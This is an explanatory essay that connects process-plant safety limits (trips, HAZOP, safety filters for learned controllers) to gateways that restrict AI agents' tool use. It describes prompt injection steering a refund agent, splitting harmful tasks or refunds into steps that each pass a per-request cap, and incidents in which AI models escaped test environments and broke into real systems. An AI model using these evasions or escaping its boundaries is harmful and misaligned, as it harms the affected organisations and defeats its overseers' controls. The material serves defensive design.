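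The operators had hours to respond, far more than the ten minutes that engineers commonly want before relying on an alarm. They did not see a high-level alarm as unusual, because staff were used to running the column above the specified level during start-up. They worried that too low a level would damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

The CSB recommended that BP give its distillation columns several level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling. It also called for displays showing how much liquid enters and leaves each column. Operators could have used such a display to see that the column was overfilling, even without a working level instrument.

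Martinez had the same gap as Texas City. Its tube temperature alarms called for troubleshooting, and no automatic action followed when the troubleshooting failed.

### Studying every operating mode

The usual way to look for hazards is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators works through the plant's drawings one section at a time. For each section, they use guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to think of deviations, then discuss each deviation's causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

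Teams tend to picture the plant running normally, but the accidents at Martinez, Monaca and Texas City happened during start-up or with equipment isolated. A more thorough team therefore repeats the questions for each mode, including warm-up, start-up, shutdown, cleaning and maintenance.

Reviewing each operating mode separately takes far more work. If a plant has 40 sections and the team considers 10 deviations for each, it has 400 questions to answer, or 2,400 if there are six operating modes. Even then, the team considers only one deviation at a time. Twenty hand-operated valves, each either open or closed, can be arranged in more than a million ways, so the team has to choose which combinations to examine.

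A hazard study may consider the right scenario and still misjudge its consequences. In June 2022, the hazard study team at Martinez considered what would happen if someone left either start-up valve open. Nobody had calculated which way the fluid would flow. According to the CSB, the team believed that extra hydrogen would flow towards the heater and called the scenario "primarily an operational issue".

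An ordinary calculation might not have corrected them. Marathon's first flow model after the accident was simplified and did not predict that most of the diesel would bypass the heater. Engineers had to walk along the pipes and record their high points before the model gave the right result.

### Reviewing changes

When a company reviews a change to a plant, it should ask whether any protection depends on the part that is about to change.

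A heat exchanger called a reboiler ruptured in the fatal explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The plant had earlier added valves that could cut off the reboiler from its pressure relief device, leaving it unprotected even if the device was in perfect condition. ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion fire* reports that the company did not effectively review either this change or the procedures it relied on to keep the valves in the right position.

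A review also has to update the records so that later staff can find out why a safeguard exists. When D.D. Williamson enlarged the relief valve on Reactor 3, it listed updating the hazard study as a task, but the boxes on the form for the action taken and the completion date are empty. Eight years later, the designers of Reactor 6 had no clear record to consult.

In a 2018 accident at Marathon's Detroit refinery, fluid bypassed a heater downstream of the protective system's flow meter. Marathon warned its other refineries and told them to survey their heaters for bypass lines. The Martinez refinery surveyed 41 heaters in 2019 and found bypasses around 14, which did not include the heater that later burst. It concluded that none of the bypasses could defeat the low-flow trip.

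Unlike the Detroit line, the start-up piping at Martinez was not designed as a bypass. It carried fluid around the heater only when the flow reversed, so staff who searched the drawings for bypasses had no particular reason to examine it.

### Removing the hazard instead

Inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself, so safety depends less on detecting it. Engineers can use smaller quantities, milder conditions or less dangerous materials, or simplify the plant so that a particular mistake is impossible. For example, after Marathon removed valve B, no one could leave it open.

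With this approach, engineers do not need to foresee every cause of excess pressure. A vessel that can withstand the highest pressure its contents can produce is safe from bursting under pressure whether the vent sticks, the cooling fails or an operator adds the wrong amount.

Engineers have to know the highest pressure the vessel could reach. Before 2012, the designers at Louisville had no test data and would probably have chosen too low a figure. In the CSB's laboratory, the mixture from Reactor 6 reached about 104 bar in a closed container, about 20 times the reactor's rating. A production vessel that strong would be very expensive, so the practical choice was a larger relief opening.

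A safer design can also introduce a new hazard. A burst disc with no valve behind it would have saved Reactor 6, but a disc cannot close again after it bursts, so the reactor could keep discharging its contents until the pressure was gone.

### Why nobody can prove the list is complete

A company can check that a hazard study covered every section of the drawings, but not that it found every hazard, because there is no full list of hazards to check it against.

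Engineers can estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams study the same plant separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two teams found 46 between them, so about 4 remain unidentified.

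The estimate is valid only if the teams' oversights are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find. But teams read the same drawings and have similar training, so they tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. At Martinez, the 2019 survey and the 2022 hazard study both missed the diversion. The CSB thinks both probably missed it because nobody regarded the start-up piping as a possible bypass.

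After the fire, Marathon checked the hazard studies for all three renewable diesel units at Martinez against its own standards. The check led to 51 more recommendations from the hazard studies and 9 from the layer of protection analyses. These additions are good evidence that the first studies were incomplete, but they do not show how much the check itself missed.

Years of safe operation do not prove that the installed limits are adequate either. The Louisville plant had made the product that exploded since at least 2012, including at least four batches in Reactor 6 in the month before the accident. Even 12 years without a runaway reaction would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of one every 4 years. If the vent valve had never stuck during a batch, the plant's record also provided little evidence about the danger of a stuck valve.

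Designers can reduce their dependence on the list by setting limits on quantities close to the harm. The low-flow trip at Martinez covered one cause of hot tubes, and only if the flow fell at the meter. A trip on tube temperature would have responded to the open valve, the covered air intakes and causes nobody had thought of. Some tubes had passed 593 °C, close to their design temperature, by 11:45 p.m., so this trip would have had more than half an hour to act.

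A trip that acts close to the point of harm has its own weaknesses. A temperature sensor measures only the spot where engineers attach it, and sensors inside a furnace can fail and cause spurious trips. The trip may also act too late to prevent the harm. Reactor 6's relief system opened at the correct pressure, but the vessel burst three minutes later.

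## Learned controllers running inside fixed limits

A trip on tube temperature at Martinez would have worked with any controller, including one that learned its own rules. Some plants now use controllers that learn from data or in a simulator, and keep their conventional alarms and interlocks. Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well.

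According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), standard reinforcement learning methods optimise a total score and do not guarantee that a process stays within its limits, either during training or afterwards. Some newer methods keep the process within its limits on average. Process plants usually need a stricter guarantee, because a vessel that stays below its pressure limit on average can still burst.

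### A distillation column in Japan

In early 2022, a learned controller ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. The plant then belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been adjusting two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady and make full use of waste heat when the weather changed.

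Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller, reports that engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant, then checked its choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global conference report sponsored by Yokogawa. The controller began moving the valves itself only after those six months.

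Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off at any time.

The controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Operators were nervous at first, and in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that they called several times to ask if they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

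A more stable version took over in April 2022, and the plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation (Yokogawa, 2023). During that year it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

Four years without a failure cannot establish that the controller is 100 per cent reliable, as one member of staff claimed. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Showing that the rate is below once in 11 years would take about 34 years without a failure. Once in 11 years is roughly the lowest dangerous failure rate that the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 lets analysts assume for an ordinary controller.

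If a learned controller on the example reactor caused a runaway 0.75 times a year rather than once in 10 years, the trip behind it would need a PFD of 0.00067 instead of 0.005, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. The true rate is probably much lower, since few control failures are dangerous, but the company would need evidence for the figure it used.

The companies' accounts leave out how often the fixed rules or interlocks had to intervene at Yokkaichi. If they never did, the four years are good evidence that the controller runs the column well, but the limits around it were hardly tested.

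### A gas plant and Google's data centres

Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers work together there to run a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by washing it with an amine solution. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator. It introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

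Initial results show 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use and much less manual intervention. The supplier published these figures itself while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Its announcement doesn't state the length of the trial or the limits on the controllers.

Google's data centres are an earlier example. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so by 2018 a newer version was making the changes directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes to predict the effects of possible actions. The system then chose the action that should use the least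 energy within its safety constraints.

The cloud system checked each action against a list of constraints set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and conventional rules were ready to take over.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 to about 30 per cent. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

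According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the 40 per cent saving Google reported for its 2016 data-centre system had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. This distinction hardly matters for the question of limits, because in either case a network trained on data chose the actions.

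### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

Google's fallback to conventional rules resembles a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller runs the plant while conditions are good, with a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly as the backup. A monitor switches between them.

Take an invented tank that must never fill above 10 metres. The complex controller adjusts the inlet valve to suit production, and the simple controller only closes it. At the fastest possible filling rate, the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute. The design then works as follows:

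1. The monitor reads the level once a minute.
2. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the level below 10 metres if the monitor waited until the next reading to switch.
3. If so, the complex controller stays in charge.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once.
5. The complex controller gets the tank back when the level has fallen well below the switching point.

Engineers calculate the switching point in much the same way as a trip setting. The level can rise by 0.2 metres before the next reading and another 0.4 metres during the two minutes the valve takes to close. The sensor may also read 0.1 metres low. To keep the level from passing 10 metres, the simple controller must take over at 10 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 9.3 metres. The calculation does not involve the complex controller, so engineers can do it without knowing how that controller works.

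A trip leaves the plant shut down until someone resets it, whereas a simple fallback controller can often keep the plant running, though less efficiently. But such a controller can't always be built. ENEOS used a learned controller on its column because conventional automation could not do the job, so the fallback there is for operators to adjust two valves by hand, and after four years they are probably out of practice.

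### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A safety filter checks each action the learned controller proposes before the action reaches the valve. The filter passes the action on unchanged unless it would bring the process too close to a limit too quickly, in which case the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable action.

Many filters decide what is acceptable with a barrier condition. Let h be the distance to the limit, which for the tank is 10 metres minus the level. The condition is that h may shrink no faster than a constant α (alpha) times h:

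dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the level is 9 metres and α is 0.1 per minute (both invented). Then h is 1 metre, and the level may rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute. At 5 metres it could rise by 0.5 metres a minute, and at 9.9 metres by only 0.01. If the level always rises as fast as the condition allows, it reaches 9.63 metres after 10 minutes and 9.95 after 30, and keeps getting closer to 10 metres without reaching it.

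To apply the condition, the filter needs a model of how the valve affects the level. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, and a pump removes 3 cubic metres of liquid a minute. With the level at 9 metres, the learned controller outputs a command for an inflow of 8 cubic metres a minute. The tank would then gain 5 cubic metres a minute, and the level would rise by 0.25 metres a minute, which is faster than the condition allows. The filter reduces the inflow to 5 cubic metres a minute, the largest value that satisfies the condition. It would have passed a command for 4 cubic metres a minute unchanged.

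When there are several valves, the filter looks for the combination of settings that satisfies every condition and differs least from the proposal. This is usually a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in a fraction of a second.

A trip set at 9.6 metres would do nothing until the level reached 9.6 metres, however fast it was rising, and would then close the valve. The filter acts earlier and more gently, so it should prevent many of the trips that an aggressive controller would otherwise cause. But it intervenes far more often than a trip, and every intervention depends on the model being right.

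The model can also be learned from data. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), an early example, added a "safety layer" to a learned controller. The researchers first recorded the effects of random actions, one step at a time, and then trained the layer on these records. This is convenient where no physical model exists, but the layer can then make the same kinds of mistakes as the controller it corrects.

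### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematics guarantees a level below 10 metres only if the model is accurate. Suppose the pump has worn and removes 2 cubic metres a minute instead of 3. The filter still calculates with 3, so it always lets in 1 cubic metre a minute too much. Starting from 9 metres, the level can pass the limit after about 11 minutes and settle at 10.5 metres, while the filter's calculations show nothing wrong.

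The measurement must also be accurate. If the level sensor reads 0.5 metres low, the filter keeps the reading below 10 metres, but the true level can again approach 10.5 metres.

The valve must also have enough effect on the level to satisfy the condition. Suppose the pump stops and rainwater enters the tank through a damaged roof at 1 cubic metre a minute. The level rises by 0.05 metres a minute even with the inlet valve shut, so no valve position satisfies the condition once the level is above 9.5 metres.

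This problem is harder to avoid on the example reactor, because closing the feed valve does not stop the liquid already in the vessel from reacting. A temperature of 95 °C may be safe with little unreacted liquid, but with a lot, the cooling system may be unable to bring the reactor back under control. A filter that checks only temperature could let the reactor reach such a state. Designers have to find a smaller set of states, here combinations of temperature and unreacted liquid, in which some available action always keeps the process inside the set. Proving that such an action always exists is difficult for a large plant, and the plant may have no instrument that measures the unreacted liquid.

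The time between calculations also matters. If α were 0.3 per minute and the filter acted only every five minutes, it could let the level rise from 9 metres at 0.3 metres a minute and not check again until the level had reached 10.5 metres.

Engineers can allow for known errors, though this restricts production somewhat. If the sensor may read 0.5 metres low, they can give the filter a limit of 9.5 metres instead of 10. If the pump may be worn, they can use its lowest likely flow in the model. With both changes, the filter would allow an inflow of only 3 cubic metres a minute at a reading of 9 metres, compared with 5 before. An unworn pump would remove all of this, so the level could not rise above 9 metres even when production required a higher level.

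A filter does not replace a trip. It usually runs on the controller's computer and uses the controller's sensors, in which case it fails when they do. Under IEC 61511, a company that built a filter to ordinary control standards could claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it, and none for accidents that start with a fault in a shared sensor.

### A filter in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed field test of such limits. DeepMind and Google ran the test with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The trial at each site lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's existing rules controlled the cooling plant on alternate days so that both faced similar weather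 and demand.

The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of a temperature setting, and 24 limits on measured results, such as water temperature. It could guarantee the action limits by checking each action before taking it, but it had to predict the results. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 measurements that would follow each one. The controller discarded any action that might break a limit, allowing a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried a less certain one to gather data.

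The building's own control system then applied further safety checks and could modify the action. If no action was safe, the existing rules took over, according to the economics survey.

The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules on the campus and 13 per cent less at the other site. It kept to the 24 limits most of the time, about as reliably as Trane's rules did. The researchers could tolerate small violations that affected comfort in a building, but such violations would not be acceptable for the pressure in a reactor.

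The researchers had trouble setting the controller's limits. Building managers could recognise a bad situation but found it hard to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the existing control rules also violated them, and the team had to revise those limits with Trane.

Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little information about the effect of changing them. Prediction networks trained on it often ignored the proposed action and used only the current state of the plant. They still scored well on past data, but a filter that uses such a network cannot distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected.

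Temperature sensors drifted during the trials, and their readings jumped after recalibration. The controller learned to compensate for some of these errors. A conventional trip would have needed a fixed allowance for them, but the learned correction is not guaranteed to be accurate.

More recent work gives encouraging results on savings but less evidence on staying within limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a controller trained on recorded data that achieved savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes research in which correcting a controller's actions after it had chosen them led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising violations during training. The review also concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from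 real deployments.

In chemical engineering, some researchers give the learner less freedom. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the learner improves an operating recipe, a sequence of simple steps such as raising a temperature steadily until some condition holds. Engineers can read the recipe before anyone uses it. The researchers have tested this method only on a simulated polymerisation reactor.

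### Moving the plant closer to its limits

A learned controller can stay within every limit and still reduce the plant's protection. If production is highest near a limit, a controller that optimises production will tend to run the plant there. Suppose the tank normally runs at 8 metres and a fault makes the level rise by 0.05 metres a minute. Operators have 40 minutes before it reaches 10 metres. If the controller has gradually raised the normal level to 9.5 metres, they have 10 minutes, even though nobody has changed the alarm or trip settings.

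The analysis behind a trip setting assumes certain starting conditions, so the company should review any lasting shift in those conditions as a change to the plant. The company can also limit the range of normal operation, as Google did.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, warns that an attacker could cause such a drift deliberately by manipulating the controller's data or objectives. The controller could then take a series of small steps that each look reasonable but together use up the safety margin. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that an AI system may optimise a plant but should never be able to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. His article is an opinion piece without test results, but the attack on Petro Rabigh supports the case for keeping the protective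 system out of the controller's reach.

### What standards and regulators allow

Standards bodies distinguish between an AI that runs the process and an AI inside the safety function. The main guidance, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers both uses, as well as AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers advice but sets no requirements. According to the report, established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

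TR 5469 sorts AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes how closely the AI is connected to a safety function, from A1, where it makes automatic decisions within the function, to D, where separation keeps it from affecting the function. The technology class describes whether engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards fully (class I), only partly (class II), or not at all (class III).

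The report also suggests three designs, summarised in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026). The first is a conventional backup that takes over in unsafe conditions, as in Simplex. The second is a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, as a filter does. The third uses several AI models and compares or combines their outputs, though models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

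Flehmig and colleagues applied this scheme to a proposed system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. Their AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If it does become flammable, a conventional emergency shutdown operates without the AI. For these reasons, they classify the AI as level D.

In their design, however, the forecast and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors, so a sensor that reads low could produce a reassuring forecast and also prevent the shutdown. A learned controller fits level D even less easily, because its mistakes can create the demands that the safety function has to meet.

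TR 5469 warns that a controller's continued learning undermines earlier testing, because the controller's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The controller in the Trane trials retrained every day. At Yokkaichi, staff work on a new model separately, so they can test each version before it runs the column, and they can return to the current model if the new one performs poorly.

The technical specification TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is still in preparation. Its first part will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on the draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

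The coming edition of IEC 61508 will limit its requirements on AI to the hazard and risk analysis. The 2025 draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has no main clause on AI. The current edition advises against using AI to correct faults in functions of SIL 2 or above.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have also begun with advice. Their joint 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, recommends judging an AI system by how independently it acts and how serious its failure would be. By those criteria, a learned controller backed by a conventional trip is easier to accept than a learned trip.

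The case for AI inside a safety function is strongest where conventional logic cannot detect the danger well. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of images, which an ordinary logic solver cannot interpret reliably. A camera system that recognises a gas leak or a person in a dangerous area could add protection. If it can only start a shutdown, and never prevent or delay one, its mistakes can interrupt production but do not weaken the existing trips. However, operators may bypass it if it raises too many false alarms.

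## What carries over to limits on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might answer customers' emails, change program code or make payments. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services, points out that the model's text affects the outside world only through these tools. He wants to control agents at the point where they reach the tools.

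His design works like an interlock. The agent runs in a closed environment that can connect only to a gateway. The gateway checks every request to use a tool against fixed rules, then forwards or refuses it.

### Refunds below $500

In Brooker's example, a customer service agent may issue refunds only below $500. The rule is ordinary code that compares two numbers, so it holds whatever the agent writes. If a customer hid instructions in an email that led the agent to request a $5,000 refund, the gateway would refuse the request.

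Even a rule this short can differ from its specification. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule that follows permits only amounts below $500. This mistake is on the safe side, though a customer owed exactly $500 would have to wait for a person to handle it.

A more serious weakness is that the gateway checks each request separately. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds of $499, every one passes and the total is $499,000. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same problem with an agent that places many orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total.

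AWS has since released Dogwood, a language for rules that take an agent's earlier requests into account. Suppose the company uses it to cap refunds at $5,000 in any 24 hours. Ten refunds of $499 come to $4,990, so the gateway refuses the eleventh. Several gaps remain:

- The cap applies to one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A new session starts a new count, so 100 sessions could again pay out $499,000.
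- The longest period a rule can cover is 24 hours, and $5,000 a day is about $1.8 million a year.
- Simultaneous requests can slip through if the rule adds up completed refunds instead of requested ones. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that all pass a $5,000 cap because none has finished when the others arrive.
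- Changing the cap ends all open sessions. New sessions start with an empty history, so the change also resets the count.
- The cap covers only refunds. An agent that can also issue store credit or send free replacements can give away the same value in another form.

The company can close the first gap by having software outside the agent assign the session IDs, or by keeping the total in the payment system. Brooker also mentions a stricter rule that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. It prevents refunds for orders that never existed, but the agent could still refund every real order, including those of customers who never asked for one.

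The table compares refunds with other things a company might want to limit.

| What the limit covers | What a gateway can measure | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Amount and running total | The money stays in the account |
| Permissions | The tool and record requested | The record stays as it was |
| Request rates | Requests per minute | The work slows down |
| Network access | Destination address | No connection |
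| Changes in several steps | Each step | The change may stay half done |
| Harmful content | The wording | The text goes unsent |
| Deception | Nothing reliable | The gateway cannot tell when to refuse |

### A quantity that changes before the harm

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the region in which a system stays safe its viability domain, much like a plant's safe operating envelope. They explain that limits on a few pressures, temperatures and flows are enough to keep a reactor inside its domain, without a detailed model of the core. A simple external device, called a guard, can enforce these limits. The first four rows of the table suit this approach because the gateway does not need to know why the agent made a request.

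Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is safe. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) use the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable when the light beam guarding the machine is clear but dangerous when something is blocking it. They gave four language models 15 such commands, each in two machine states that called for opposite answers.

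Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when the prompt included the safety rules. With the state, the best model got both answers right for 13 of the 15 commands, and the worst model did so for none. A simple program that applied the rules got both answers right for all 15, but only because the same rules defined the correct answers. The researchers wrote most of the test themselves, and it is too small to rank the models. Their main point does not depend on the test results, because a filter that receives identical information in two cases cannot reliably give opposite answers.

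For refunds, the gateway therefore needs the order's history as well as the amount, and it should get that history from the company's records instead of from the agent. It may also need to check whether conditions are normal, because a refund limit that suits ordinary trading could be wrong during a product recall, much as some plants' limits did not cover start-up. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for a separate check that an agent is working within the conditions its designers intended.

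Deception and harmful content can't be measured directly, as pressure can. A false sentence can look like a true one, and a filter that judges wording can miss an encoded message. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, except in trivial cases, nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce forbidden output. The paper also describes harmful tasks that an agent can split into harmless-looking steps. A gateway can record the steps, but it can detect the dangerous combination only if someone has listed it beforehand.

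### When refusing is unsafe

For most requests, refusal is a good safe state. If a rule depends on the session's history and a request has no session ID, the AWS gateway fails safe by rejecting the request, much as a cut cable trips a reactor.

Blocking an agent halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted the old copies but not yet written the new ones. If the gateway blocks the agent at that point, the records are lost. Designers can group database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but they can't do this with an email the agent has already sent.

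In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. If a filter only blocks the agent's commands, the car still hits the obstacle. The researchers built a guardrail, a filter that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

The guardrail relies on a margin, written ℓ, which in the driving test is the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For each situation, it estimates

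V = the largest value, over all possible courses of action, of the smallest ℓ that follows

Suppose steering left would bring the car as close as 2 metres to an obstacle, and every other choice would bring it closer. V is then 2 metres. If V is negative, the car will crash whatever the agent does. The guardrail allows an action if V is predicted to stay positive afterwards, and otherwise takes over the steering.

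This resembles the barrier condition for the tank, but the guardrail is a small language model that takes a written description of the scene as input and learns by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers used the guardrail with several larger models without retraining it.

In the driving simulation, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2 per cent, so some of the situations were very hard to escape. Five general-purpose models did the same job without special training. The best of them, a version of GPT-5, succeeded in 39.5 per cent of runs.

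A conventional filter that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the filter refused an action. On a real road, the car would have kept moving at 10 metres a second.

In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a basket under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One basket held seven items costing $469.89. An unguarded model removed the wrong five and left items costing $118.98, while the guardrail left two items costing $40.94. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight baskets, but so did the general-purpose model GPT-4o with no special training, so this test is weak evidence that such training is necessary.

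These results are promising for an agent that has no safe way to stop, but they fall far short of the standards for process plants. If each driving run counted as one demand, the guardrail's PFD would be about 0.19, too high even for SIL 1. Its estimates of its ability to recover also tended to be too high, and it correctly flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which it failed. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed definition of safety.

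A learned guardrail is also less simple than Bloomfield and Rushby's guard, and so harder to check. Where a quantity can be measured, a company could put a fixed gateway behind the guardrail, as a plant keeps a trip behind a safety filter.

### Time to act

A gateway checks an action before it happens, so it does not need to allow for a delay like the ten seconds a valve might take to close. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says developers typically report that checking a rule like the one in the refund example takes less than a millisecond.

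Response time matters more when harm builds up from actions the gateway permits. An agent that issues two $499 refunds a second could pay out almost $600,000 in the ten minutes that process engineers commonly allow for answering an alarm. If the gateway permits only one refund a minute, the agent could pay out at most $4,990 in that time.

AWS offers such rate limits per second and per minute. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026), a company can tie them to a user's identity, so starting a new session should not reset them. The limits apply to requests and computing use, not dollars, so one refund a minute could still add up to about $719,000 in a day. The company therefore needs both a rate limit, which gives people time to respond, and a cap on the total refunded.

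### Keeping the limit outside the model

Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse large refunds, but the limit then depends on the model it is meant to restrict, like a trip that runs on the same computer as the controller. Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on adjusting the AI itself to reduce risk, which they said "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

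Some designs for physical equipment keep the AI model separate from the code that checks its commands. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for a synchrotron, a large machine that produces X-rays for research. Before any command reaches a motor, fixed code on the server checks it in five ways, including against limits on the motor's position and speed. The developers tested the checks with four models on a simulated controller. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for process plants. The model can only propose actions, a separate validator checks them, and a conventional fallback takes over when the validator rejects one. The plant's existing interlocks and protective system stay in place.

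A gateway on a separate computer can still depend on the agent for information. If the agent's software supplies the session ID, the gateway's running total has much the same weakness as a trip that shares a sensor with the controller. The agent also must not have access to the passwords for changing the gateway's rules, because the Triton attack showed that an intruder who gains access to a safety system can reprogram it.

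AWS lets customers describe a rule in everyday language, which software then translates into code. If the translation is wrong, the gateway will enforce the wrong limit every time. This is a systematic failure, so someone who understands the code needs to check it against what the customer intended.

### Testing the boundary that was built

A gateway is much easier to test than a shut-off valve. Every hour, the company can send a request for a $600 refund, confirm that the gateway refuses it and check that no money has moved. The test costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt other work.

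Such a test would also catch a forgotten bypass. AWS customers can run a new rule in a trial mode that records what the rule would have decided without blocking anything. This is a sensible way to look for false stops, but if nobody switches the rule to full enforcement, the company will have a limit on record that does not stop any actions.

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic found that some of its own boundaries had not been in place while it tested how well its Claude models could attack computer systems. Across three incidents, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments.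 The models acted as though they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

The equivalent of a process plant's on-site tests would be trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each series of runs. This would probably have shown that the boundary was open.

A simple connection test might not have been enough in an incident at OpenAI, another AI developer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The boundary did exist in that case, so the test could have passed.

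Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. This ratio cannot be used as a failure rate for future tests, because the six runs came from three incidents and so were not independent, and because the ratio depends on which tasks the models had and how the environments were set up.

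### An agent may search for gaps

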